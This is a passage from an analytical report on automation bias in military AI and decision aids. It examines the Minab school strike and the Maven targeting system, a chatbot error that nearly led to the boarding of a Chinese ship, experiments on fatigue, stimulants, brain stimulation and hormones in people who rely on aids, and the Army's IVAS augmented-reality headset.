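3. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war. Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.
4. Planners used Maven, the software that combines sensor data and proposes targets, to organise and rank them. The site's old classification went into this process uncorrected.
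5. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. Confidence that it was military remained high at every stage.
6. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site.
7. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Reviewers had looked at the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

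The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Images from about 2019 may already have shown some of the changes, because the analyst noticed them that year and Bloomberg's sources said the earliest changes were almost a decade old. If so, outdated imagery is only part of the explanation, and reviewers also failed to recognise what it showed.

The number of reviewers at Minab gave less protection than it might seem, because the whole chain of review apparently relied on the same faulty data. If five people each have an even chance of catching a wrong target and check independently, at least one will catch it about 97 per cent of the time, but if all five consult only the same outdated entry, none will. Operators have the same problem when they share faulty data with an aid.

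### Whether personnel relied too much on Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag stale intelligence. These personnel took the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound, which can lead to an omission error. But the officials were speaking generally about some of the staff. To show that this caused the Minab strike, investigators would have to find that someone reviewing the school skipped a check because Maven had given no warning.

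Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Users may still have relied on Maven too much, since software can work as specified while its users expect it to do something it was not designed to do. Under Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust in Maven's ability to combine data should not have extended to the accuracy of those data. If trainers or commanders had encouraged that expectation, the fault would lie more with procedures than with individual reviewers.

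After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Building these tools was not an admission that the earlier version was faulty.

Reviewers may check less carefully once they have the new tools, as they may with any aid that improves. The tools will also miss errors like the one at Minab unless they have evidence from outside the faulty record, such as the 2019 note or recent imagery, because rereading the same database entry will not reveal an inconsistency.

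### Earlier reports that blamed people

In March, officials and former officials who spoke to journalists emphasized human error over AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the compound had probably been on a list of targets analysts had built up over decades. His sources said that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes a New York Times report from the same month in which officials attributed the strike to "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

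These accounts conflict less with Bloomberg's than the headlines suggest. Both sets of sources say people failed to correct an old classification. The later account adds that some people expected the software to detect such errors, which is also a human failing.

It remains unclear whether Maven first proposed the Minab school as a target or only processed an existing entry. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, while Albergotti's sources thought it came from the older list. Figures for Maven's total output don't show where the entry came from. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets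 that day.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this particular mistake, because a closer look at satellite imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. The military had software that could compare satellite images over time, but he says reviewers usually sent it a target only after noticing an anomaly. Under that practice, a reviewer who noticed nothing would not have requested the comparison that might have revealed the walls.

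Running the software on every target would avoid this problem but create false alarms, because military sites also get new walls. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 targets with one school, software that flagged the school and 10 per cent of the valid targets would raise about 101 alarms, only one of them correct. Reviewers who grew used to dismissing false alarms might dismiss the school too. Even so, carefully checking 101 sites would take far less time than checking all 1,000 with the same care.

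### Which causes the evidence supports at Minab

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual automation bias | Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and public information showed the school | Whether those people reviewed this site, and what they looked at |
| Orders and procedures | Vetting of the underlying intelligence was optional, and image comparison depended on someone noticing an anomaly | Whether commanders ordered either check |
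| Time and staffing | More than 1,000 targets to approve in days, and a civilian-harm team of one | How long anyone spent on this target |
| Bad data | An old classification, an unconnected 2019 note and outdated imagery | Why repeated reviews did not correct the entry |

Bad data is the best-supported explanation. Sources in March and September agreed on this, including people who otherwise played down the role of AI. CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, also said that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

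Bad data can't be the whole explanation, because better information was easy to find. Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. That evidence was probably accessible in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, so automation bias may be to blame, but it may also be that nobody had the time or the duty to look.

One civilian-harm specialist could have done little. If planners had three 12-hour days to assess 1,000 targets, one person could have spent about two minutes on each target, and a team of ten about 22 minutes. Two minutes might be enough for a web search, but not for comparing several years of satellite images. The shortage of staff was also partly the result of a policy decision to cut them.

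The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. A shortage of experienced staff could therefore weaken reviews even where commanders ordered them.

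Individual automation bias has the weakest direct support of the four explanations. Bloomberg's sources make it plausible, but nobody has published a reviewer's screen record or testimony about the school. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI than on information from officers, but that experiment doesn't settle what happened at Minab. The reviewers may have believed they were confirming an established military record rather than following an AI's suggestion.

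A single strike is also not enough to estimate how often the process selected the wrong targets. Klare reports a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, all supposedly legitimate. If 99.9 per cent were legitimate, at least 13 would still have been wrong. The New York Times and other outlets have reported visible destruction of civilian facilities, but estimating an error rate would require independently assessing a representative sample of targets.

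### The unpublished inquiry and the death toll

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. Pfeiffer (2026), in *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, reports that NPR has since confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding that the US was responsible.

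In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said it was continuing. News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no published report.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to describe the inquiry as unfinished. Giving the report to the committee would not necessarily make it public.

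Until the report is available, outsiders must rely on officials who may have reasons to emphasise particular causes. Blaming old data can protect the commanders who approved the strike, and blaming the software can protect the people who trained its users. The many news outlets that repeated Bloomberg's findings did not independently confirm them. A United Nations fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but this legal judgement does not establish which reviewer made which mistake.

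The death toll is also disputed. Bloomberg counts more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a clinic technician. The news outlet Drop Site also reported at least 156 deaths after interviewing parents, teachers and rescue workers. Iran's state-run Press TV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and Klare gives more than 170.

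### A false report about a Chinese ship

Staff caught another error during the same war before anyone acted on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September that US forces had prepared an operation because of a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises their account in detail.

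An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Four sources said that forces moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered the mistake.

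One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

Keating says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's conclusion without properly checking it against the intelligence. Other officials found the error when they looked again, so evidence against the conclusion was probably available. But it is unclear how clearly the manifest contradicted the chatbot, or how much of the intelligence the analyst read.

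The commanders made a different mistake, because they seem not to have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the report was in a format that military decision-makers usually regard as reliable. Like the officers on the Vincennes, they relied on what they took to be a colleague's work. The Israeli personnel who were more cautious about information from an AI knew where it came from. Labelling AI-generated conclusions would let commanders be similarly cautious, though it might also make them reject some that were correct.

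Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where information came from. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often analysts circulate false reports with and without chatbots. CNN's account of one error does not include that comparison.

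Some evidence suggests that procedures were at fault. US officials told CNN there was no single set of standards for verifying information from these systems, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, but this was an impression, not a measured difference. Requiring someone to check each chatbot conclusion against its original sources might have caught the error before the report circulated, whatever the analyst's age.

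The evidence on time pressure is more general. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports intelligence officials' concerns that rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to work faster. Nobody has said publicly how much time this analyst had, or whether the office was short of staff.

Bad data is the least supported explanation, because CNN's sources blamed the chatbot's interpretation and not a false manifest. This may partly explain why the error was easier to catch than the one at Minab. Officials could compare the report with the underlying intelligence, whereas reviewers of the Minab target would have found the same mistake in their main database. The stakes and workload differed too. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single operation that could have led to a confrontation with Beijing, while the school was one of more than 1,000 targets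 awaiting approval.

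## Stimulants, sleep loss and brain stimulation in people who use automated aids

Crews on long operations often go short of sleep, and some take stimulants to stay awake. In the experiment closest to the question of how this affects their use of automated aids, tired people checked the aid's advice more, although one might expect fatigue to make operators check less carefully and a stimulant to correct this.

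### Students who checked more when they were tired

In 2011, psychologists in Berlin reported an experiment in which 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When a component failed, they had to identify it and order the right repair. An aid diagnosed the fault for all of them. Half the students then ordered the repair themselves, while for the rest the aid carried it out once they approved. All the students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the experimenters warned them to do so because the aid was good but not perfect.

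Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students had the night session first. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half the students were therefore rested when the aid first failed, and the other half were tired.

| | Rested | After more than 20 hours awake |
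|---|---|---|
| Relevant readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The commission errors look like weak automation bias, because less thorough checking seems to explain them. Rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5 per cent of the readings they needed to test it, while those who caught it had opened all of them.

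The difference in commission errors would no longer be statistically significant if two tired students had followed the wrong diagnosis instead of one.

The students took more care at night, but they also responded more slowly to a secondary task and reported a higher workload. Those with the more automated aid dealt with faults as fast at night as by day, but had particular trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it. That trouble is a problem for proposals to use body sensors to detect fatigue and switch on more automation. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* (Honn, Morris and colleagues, 2023) described the value of such real-time adaptation against sleep loss as unknown.

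One explanation is that tired people keep up their performance on the task they consider most important and neglect others. The students kept up their fault diagnosis because it was their main task. In a busy command post, tired operators may neglect to check the aid, as the attention model of complacency would suggest.

The Berlin researchers also suggested that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, but other evidence suggests the opposite. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* links fatigue to a preference for short-term rewards and cites a gambling experiment with people who had gone 49 hours without sleep. They had been awake more than twice as long as the students had when their night session began, so caution after one missed night may not last through a second.

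Tired people may also find it harder to handle an aid that starts to fail repeatedly than one that fails once. In a Washington State University experiment described in *sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*, researchers kept 13 of 26 healthy adults awake for 62 hours. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports the conclusion that sleep loss may make it difficult to adapt to the unexpected. The participants had no automated aid, but an operator whose aid deteriorates under jamming would have to adapt in a similar way.

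### Military personnel awake for 24 hours

Trained personnel using a realistic aid did not clearly become more careful. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty US service members whose job includes searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. Participants searched images at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without sleeping in between. Each person had an aid that circled possible targets in three of the sessions, and worked without it in one of the first two, while still alert. The aid missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects, at the same rate throughout.

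| Sessions with the aid | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how people used the aid. Their evidence is good for correct cues, where the analysis favoured "no change" by nearly ten to one. For wrong cues, the evidence was almost exactly balanced, so the experiment cannot show whether tired operators accepted fewer of them. Each session also had only five main targets, so rejecting one correct cue raised a person's rejection rate by at least 20 percentage points.

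Everyone did the tired sessions last, so practice could also have hidden some harm from fatigue. Average time on the task fell from 103 minutes when rested to 73 minutes the next morning. In contrast, the Berlin students took longer over each diagnosis at night, and half of them had their night session first.

The aid did not noticeably help even rested people, who found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with it and 78.7 per cent without it. Nobody worked without the aid while tired, so the experiment cannot show whether it protected people from the effects of sleep loss. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did, because people in their earlier study had also kept up their performance overnight, without an aid.

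Operators' trust in the aid fell overnight without a matching fall in their use of it, so the questionnaire was again a poor guide to reliance. The change in confidence may matter more, because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. Operators became more confident in their false alarms but not in their correct finds, which made their ratings less useful for telling which finds were real. A tired operator's mistake could therefore seem more certain to a commander than it would have the day before.

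### What stimulants restore

Neither of these experiments tested an enhancement. Smith and colleagues told participants that caffeine or nicotine would make their data unusable. This was necessary to isolate the effects of fatigue, but it made the experiment unlike a normal night watch. Anyone predicting how a stimulant would affect reliance on an automated aid has to combine these results with drug trials in which people worked without one.

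*Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005) reports a study of 48 healthy young adults who stayed awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, groups of 12 took 600 mg of caffeine (roughly six cups of coffee), 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs improved simple reaction speed and alertness compared with the placebo. Their effects on executive function, the mental control needed to plan and to switch between tasks, were mixed.

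*Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) tested 41 military subjects, who took 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo on three occasions. Subjects who took either drug did better than the placebo group on reaction time, logical reasoning and short-term memory.

These benefits help a pilot who is trying to stay awake, but quick reactions alone do not make anyone open a second display. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* notes that sleep loss affects some mental abilities more than others. A drug that restores alertness may therefore leave judgement impaired.

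### Overconfidence under modafinil

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) found that modafinil made people overestimate how well they were performing, especially two to four hours after the dose. They considered the drug safe and effective at countering the effects of sleep loss on performance, but wanted its subjective effects to be better understood before anyone recommended it for that use.

The finding may depend on how people take the drug. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, point out that it came from a relatively large single dose (300 mg) given to people already short of sleep. Crews could instead take smaller doses through the day to prevent a decline, and the 1997 result does not show that this would make them overconfident.

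Overconfidence could make an operator rely on an aid too little or too much. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80 per cent of the time and an aid is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. The operator should accept the aid's answer whenever the two disagree. If a drug makes the operator believe they are right 95 per cent of the time, they will override the aid whenever it disagrees with them, and accuracy will fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

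Suppose a glance at one instrument catches half of the aid's errors and a full check catches nine in ten. An overconfident operator who thinks the glance is as good as the full check will stop there. In 100 decisions with 10 wrong labels, they will miss five errors instead of one. Operators seem more likely to under-rely on the aid when they form a judgement before seeing its advice, and to over-rely on it when they see the label first and only have to confirm it.

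A stimulant might also remove the caution that protected the Berlin students. If they checked more because they knew they were tired, a drug that made them feel alert could lead them to check less before it fully restored their judgement. This inference combines two separate lines of research and could be wrong. None of these drug trials measured whether people followed or overrode an aid, and Smith and colleagues' 2025 experiment did not test the idea either, because it excluded stimulants.

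A direct test would give tired operators either modafinil or a placebo, insert wrong advice two to four hours later, and record their confidence, checks and overrides. If each person received one wrong recommendation, about 20 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Berlin. Detecting a rise in commission errors from 6 to 20 per cent would take about 90 per group, far more than the 12 in the 2005 drug trial.

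### Brain stimulation

The US Air Force has also tested transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which stimulates the brain with a weak electric current. In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2014), 19 people watched for occasional targets over a long session. They detected more targets with tDCS than with sham stimulation.

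In *Acceleration of image analyst training with transcranial direct current stimulation* (2013), McKinley, McIntire and colleagues taught 27 active-duty personnel to find targets in radar images. Those who received brain stimulation searched more accurately than those who received sham stimulation or none.

Nelson, McKinley and colleagues tested multitasking in *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (2016). Twenty people from an Air Force base did several flight-related tasks at once while the workload increased. The rate at which they processed information levelled off at about 1.3 bits per second with real stimulation and 1.0 with sham stimulation.

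With nine or ten people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so any significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects in healthy populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled results on single sessions of tDCS in healthy people and found no significant effect in any of its 59 analyses. In a reply the same year, Price and Hamilton objected to how the review had selected and combined its data. Medina and Cason (2017) instead examined the distribution of published significant results, and also found no convincing evidence that tDCS affects cognition.

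The Air Force results are therefore promising at best, and none of the three experiments tested whether people catch an aid's errors. The multitasking experiment could be adapted to test this fairly easily, because its tasks resemble the mix of tracking and monitoring in the 1993 complacency experiments. If tDCS increases how much people can handle at once, they should have more attention left for monitoring, though they might use it for tracking instead.

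### A dopamine-related gene and wrong advice

Some people resist wrong advice much better than others, and part of the reason may be biological. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) examines a gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemicals affect working memory, which people need to compare an aid's advice with what they see. Low enzyme activity is thought to leave more dopamine relative to norepinephrine.

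The researchers selected 100 participants from 795 genotyped people, 50 with variants associated with low enzyme activity and 50 with variants associated with high activity. Participants had 10 seconds to decide which friendly artillery unit should engage which enemy unit on a map. They worked first without an aid, then with one that was always right, and finally with one that was right 80 per cent of the time. They could click a button to see the distances on which a recommendation was based.

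| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Without an aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| With the 80% aid, all trials | 89.9% | 87.6% |

Wrong advice lowered the high-activity group's accuracy to about seven percentage points below its accuracy when working alone. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than it had alone, perhaps because it had practised more by then. Both groups were more accurate overall with the imperfect aid than without it, and more accurate than the aid itself.

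The low-activity group also checked the distances more than twice as often when the advice was wrong, but no more often when it was right. They could not have known in advance which recommendations were wrong, so they had probably noticed a problem on the map before they clicked. If so, they did better because they were better at recognising doubtful advice, which also led to some of the extra checking.

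Armies should not select operators by this gene. Parasuraman and colleagues called for replication in larger samples, and studies that link one gene to a complex behaviour have often failed to replicate. The published statistics also contain minor errors. For example, Parasuraman and colleagues describe a difference in overall accuracy as non-significant, although the test value just passes the usual threshold. Even if the result is right, the two groups overlap considerably. Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen person from the low-activity group would resist wrong advice better than one from the high-activity group only about 70 per cent of the time. Armies could measure this resistance directly by giving candidates some wrong recommendations.

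The genetic finding does not show that drugs which increase dopamine activity, such as dextroamphetamine, would help people resist wrong advice. The researchers did not measure anyone's dopamine, and a single dose may not have the same effect as a lifelong genetic difference. Modafinil, which is also thought to act partly on dopamine, reportedly made people's self-assessment worse.

### Oxytocin and humanlike machines

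Researchers have tested whether the hormone oxytocin affects how readily people follow an automated aid. In a placebo-controlled experiment published in 2017, 84 healthy men did a pattern-recognition task with recommendations from agents that ranged from machine-like to humanlike. Men who received the placebo trusted and followed the more humanlike agents less. Oxytocin increased trust, compliance and performance with an avatar in the middle of the range, but made little difference with the agents at either end.

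Performance rose along with compliance, so the extra reliance on the avatar seems mostly justified. With a less accurate agent, the same increase in compliance could have caused more commission errors. The effect appeared with only some of the agents, so it may also be due to chance, and the wider evidence on oxytocin has weakened. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* reports that one well-known effect did not recur. Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, say that only one early study had found a link between oxytocin and trust in humans.

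A newer experiment measured people's own oxytocin instead of giving them any. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had men talk with a humanoid robot that either gestured and made eye contact or stayed still. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that fifty men discussed which item would help them survive on a desert island and ranked paintings, while a hidden operator controlled the robot. The robot behaved sensibly for two rounds, then began to interrupt and give illogical reasons for its advice.

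After these errors, the robot's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. When the expressive robot made errors, men with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues suggest the hormone may make people more alert to a partner's bad behaviour. The errors always came last in the main procedure, so time could account for some of the hormonal change. Further analyses with a varied order weakly supported the same pattern.

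These results don't necessarily contradict the 2017 experiment, because a dose of oxytocin can have different effects from the body's own response to an annoying partner. Neither result is a reason to give soldiers oxytocin. The men were sensible to reject illogical advice, but ranking paintings has no right answer, so the robot experiment could not show whether they would also have rejected good advice. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, add that all the participants were young men who met only one robot design. An air-defence console has no face or gestures, so the effects of expressiveness may not apply to it.

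## Head-worn displays, exoskeletons and body sensors

A headset changes how an aid's advice looks. An operator at an air-defence console reads a label on a screen and has to find the aircraft on the radar picture, while a soldier in an augmented-reality headset sees the marker and the thing it marks in the same place. The headset tracks the soldier's head movements and redraws the image to match, so the marker stays on a particular tank or doorway as the soldier looks around. Researchers call this a *world-referenced* display. In a *screen-referenced* display, the symbols stay at a fixed point in the wearer's view, whatever lies behind them.

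Either kind saves the soldier from looking down at a handheld screen but adds clutter to the view. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments on this trade-off. A marker that quickly draws the eye to one object may also draw it away from others.

### A nuclear device beside a marked tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested eight civilians and eight Army personnel. Participants sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain and wore glasses that simulated a headset. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed the way to every tank and half the mines, but never to soldiers, and turned into a target marker once the object was in view.

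On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, always close to a tank or a soldier. The arrow never pointed to the device, but the researchers made it stand out more from the background than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

Participants found mines much faster with the arrow, and just as accurately. They made more omission errors when the nuclear device was near a marked tank, finding it 53 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when it was near an unmarked soldier.

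Yeh and colleagues attribute the loss to *cognitive tunnelling*, in which the cue draws attention away from everything else. The procedure might also explain it. Participants could report only one object per trial, and the display went dark once they did. Because the arrow led them to the tank within seconds, they had less time to come across the device. A soldier on patrol could keep looking after finding the tank, which might reduce the loss, but would also have less reason to expect a second target than someone who had been told about it.

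The marker's position also affected how accurately people could say whether a tank or soldier they had found was friendly. They were more accurate with the screen-referenced display than with the world-referenced one, which placed the marker directly over the target. The researchers had anticipated that a marker might hide details needed for identification. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it matters for a device meant to help soldiers decide whom to shoot.

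### Less reliable cues and more realistic images

The cues in the 1998 experiment always led to a real target. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets with cues that were either 100 or 75 per cent reliable. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable, as the attention model of complacency predicts. A more reliable cue may therefore make a soldier more likely to miss anything the cue does not mark.

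Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that more realistic images increased reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. Realism did not directly affect trust, and she attributed its effects to targets being harder to see in a detailed scene. Relying more on a good cue is sensible when the target is hard to see, so the result is not clear evidence of automation bias.

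### When the arrow points to the wrong object

A later experiment used a real headset, Microsoft's HoloLens 2; the US Army originally based its own headset on the same product line. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, seated 56 students in front of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, the students had five seconds to study a picture of the object they had to find. They searched unaided or with one of three aids: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view.

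For half the students, two of every 12 cues were wrong. On those trials the target was missing from the room, and the cue indicated a similar object that differed in features such as colour and shape. The students should then have reported that the target was absent. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

| Aid | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong | Average with two wrong cues in 12 (calculated) |
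|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 74% |

Students searching without a cue were right about 65 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that 57 per cent of answers were correct with a wrong picture cue, but this appears to be the error rate. When the cue was wrong, results were almost the same with the map as with the arrow.

Even the imperfect arrow helped on average. If students' accuracy with right cues and with wrong cues stayed the same at other levels of reliability, the arrow would beat searching unaided when it was right more than about 68 per cent of the time, and would beat the picture when it was right more than about 77 per cent of the time. The arrow was also the fastest aid, while students with the picture took longer than students with no aid.

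Per 100 searches, the arrow led to about five more errors than the picture on wrong cues and about 7.5 fewer on right ones. The arrow led to fewer errors overall, but the picture would be the better choice if an error on a wrong cue were more than 1.5 times as harmful as an error on a right one. For a soldier, an error on a wrong cue might mean shooting a civilian who resembles the target, while an error on a right cue might mean losing track of the target.

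Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors students made when the arrow was wrong to automation bias. But students with the arrow had to compare the object with a picture they had seen seconds earlier, while those with the picture could compare the two directly. Some students in the arrow group may have checked the object but misremembered the target. Testing a headset that showed both the arrow and the picture would help separate the two explanations, and such a headset might combine the arrow's speed with the picture's protection against errors.

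The participants were psychology students looking for toy blocks, and each saw only two wrong cues of each type. However, Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers received cues that were 85 per cent reliable, either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more than the handheld display when it was right, but did more harm when it marked something that was not a target.

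The US Army has known about this problem since at least 2018, when a researcher from its night-vision laboratory co-authored *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal et al., 2018).

### The Army's goggles

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was the US Army's attempt to give such a headset to more than 100,000 infantry and other close-combat soldiers. It combined thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, maps and a link to the rifle sight that let soldiers see what the weapon was pointing at. The Army signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2018 worth up to $22 billion over ten years.

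The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), observed the main trial of IVAS 1.0 at Fort Bragg in 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and night, with both sets of equipment. The results appear in DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the office's annual report:

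- The company was more successful in its missions with its usual equipment.
- On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.
- Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, headache, nausea or neck strain.
- Soldiers preferred their existing equipment. Among other complaints, they said that they could not tell friend from foe and had limited peripheral vision.

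Three missions are too few to measure how much the headset reduced the company's performance, and soldiers had far more practice with their old night-vision goggles. But the firing range results and the soldiers' complaints also suggest that they performed worse with the headset. DOT&E said the following year that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the version tested did not represent the one the Army would eventually produce.

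| Version | Main changes | Operational test | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First version for fielding | 2022 | The Army bought 5,000 |
| 1.1 | Better low-light sensor and reliability | None | The Army bought 5,000 |
| 1.2 | New shape, with a field of view of 60 degrees instead of 70 | Planned for April 2025, then cancelled | About 400 sets inform the design of the successor |

In August 2024 the Army assessed version 1.2 of IVAS with two infantry squads at a base in Washington State, looking at its sensors, its fit with the soldiers' weapons and its ability to work with robots. DOT&E did not count this or the programme's other internal events as operational tests. In its report for 2025, DOT&E recorded that the Army would not test, produce or field any version of IVAS in future.

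According to Seck's *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that version 1.2 of the goggles had not adequately fixed the poor low-light performance or the extra weight on the helmet. The Army will keep nearly 10,000 headsets of the earlier versions in storage.

DOT&E's yearly entries describe no test in which IVAS gave soldiers a wrong cue, partly because the versions they cover mainly displayed sensor images, maps and the view from the weapon. If a soldier cannot tell friend from foe because the display is poor, being more sceptical of automated advice would not help. The trials therefore show that a headset can make soldiers worse at fighting even when it gives them no advice, but they provide no evidence about automation bias.

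### Headsets that recognise threats

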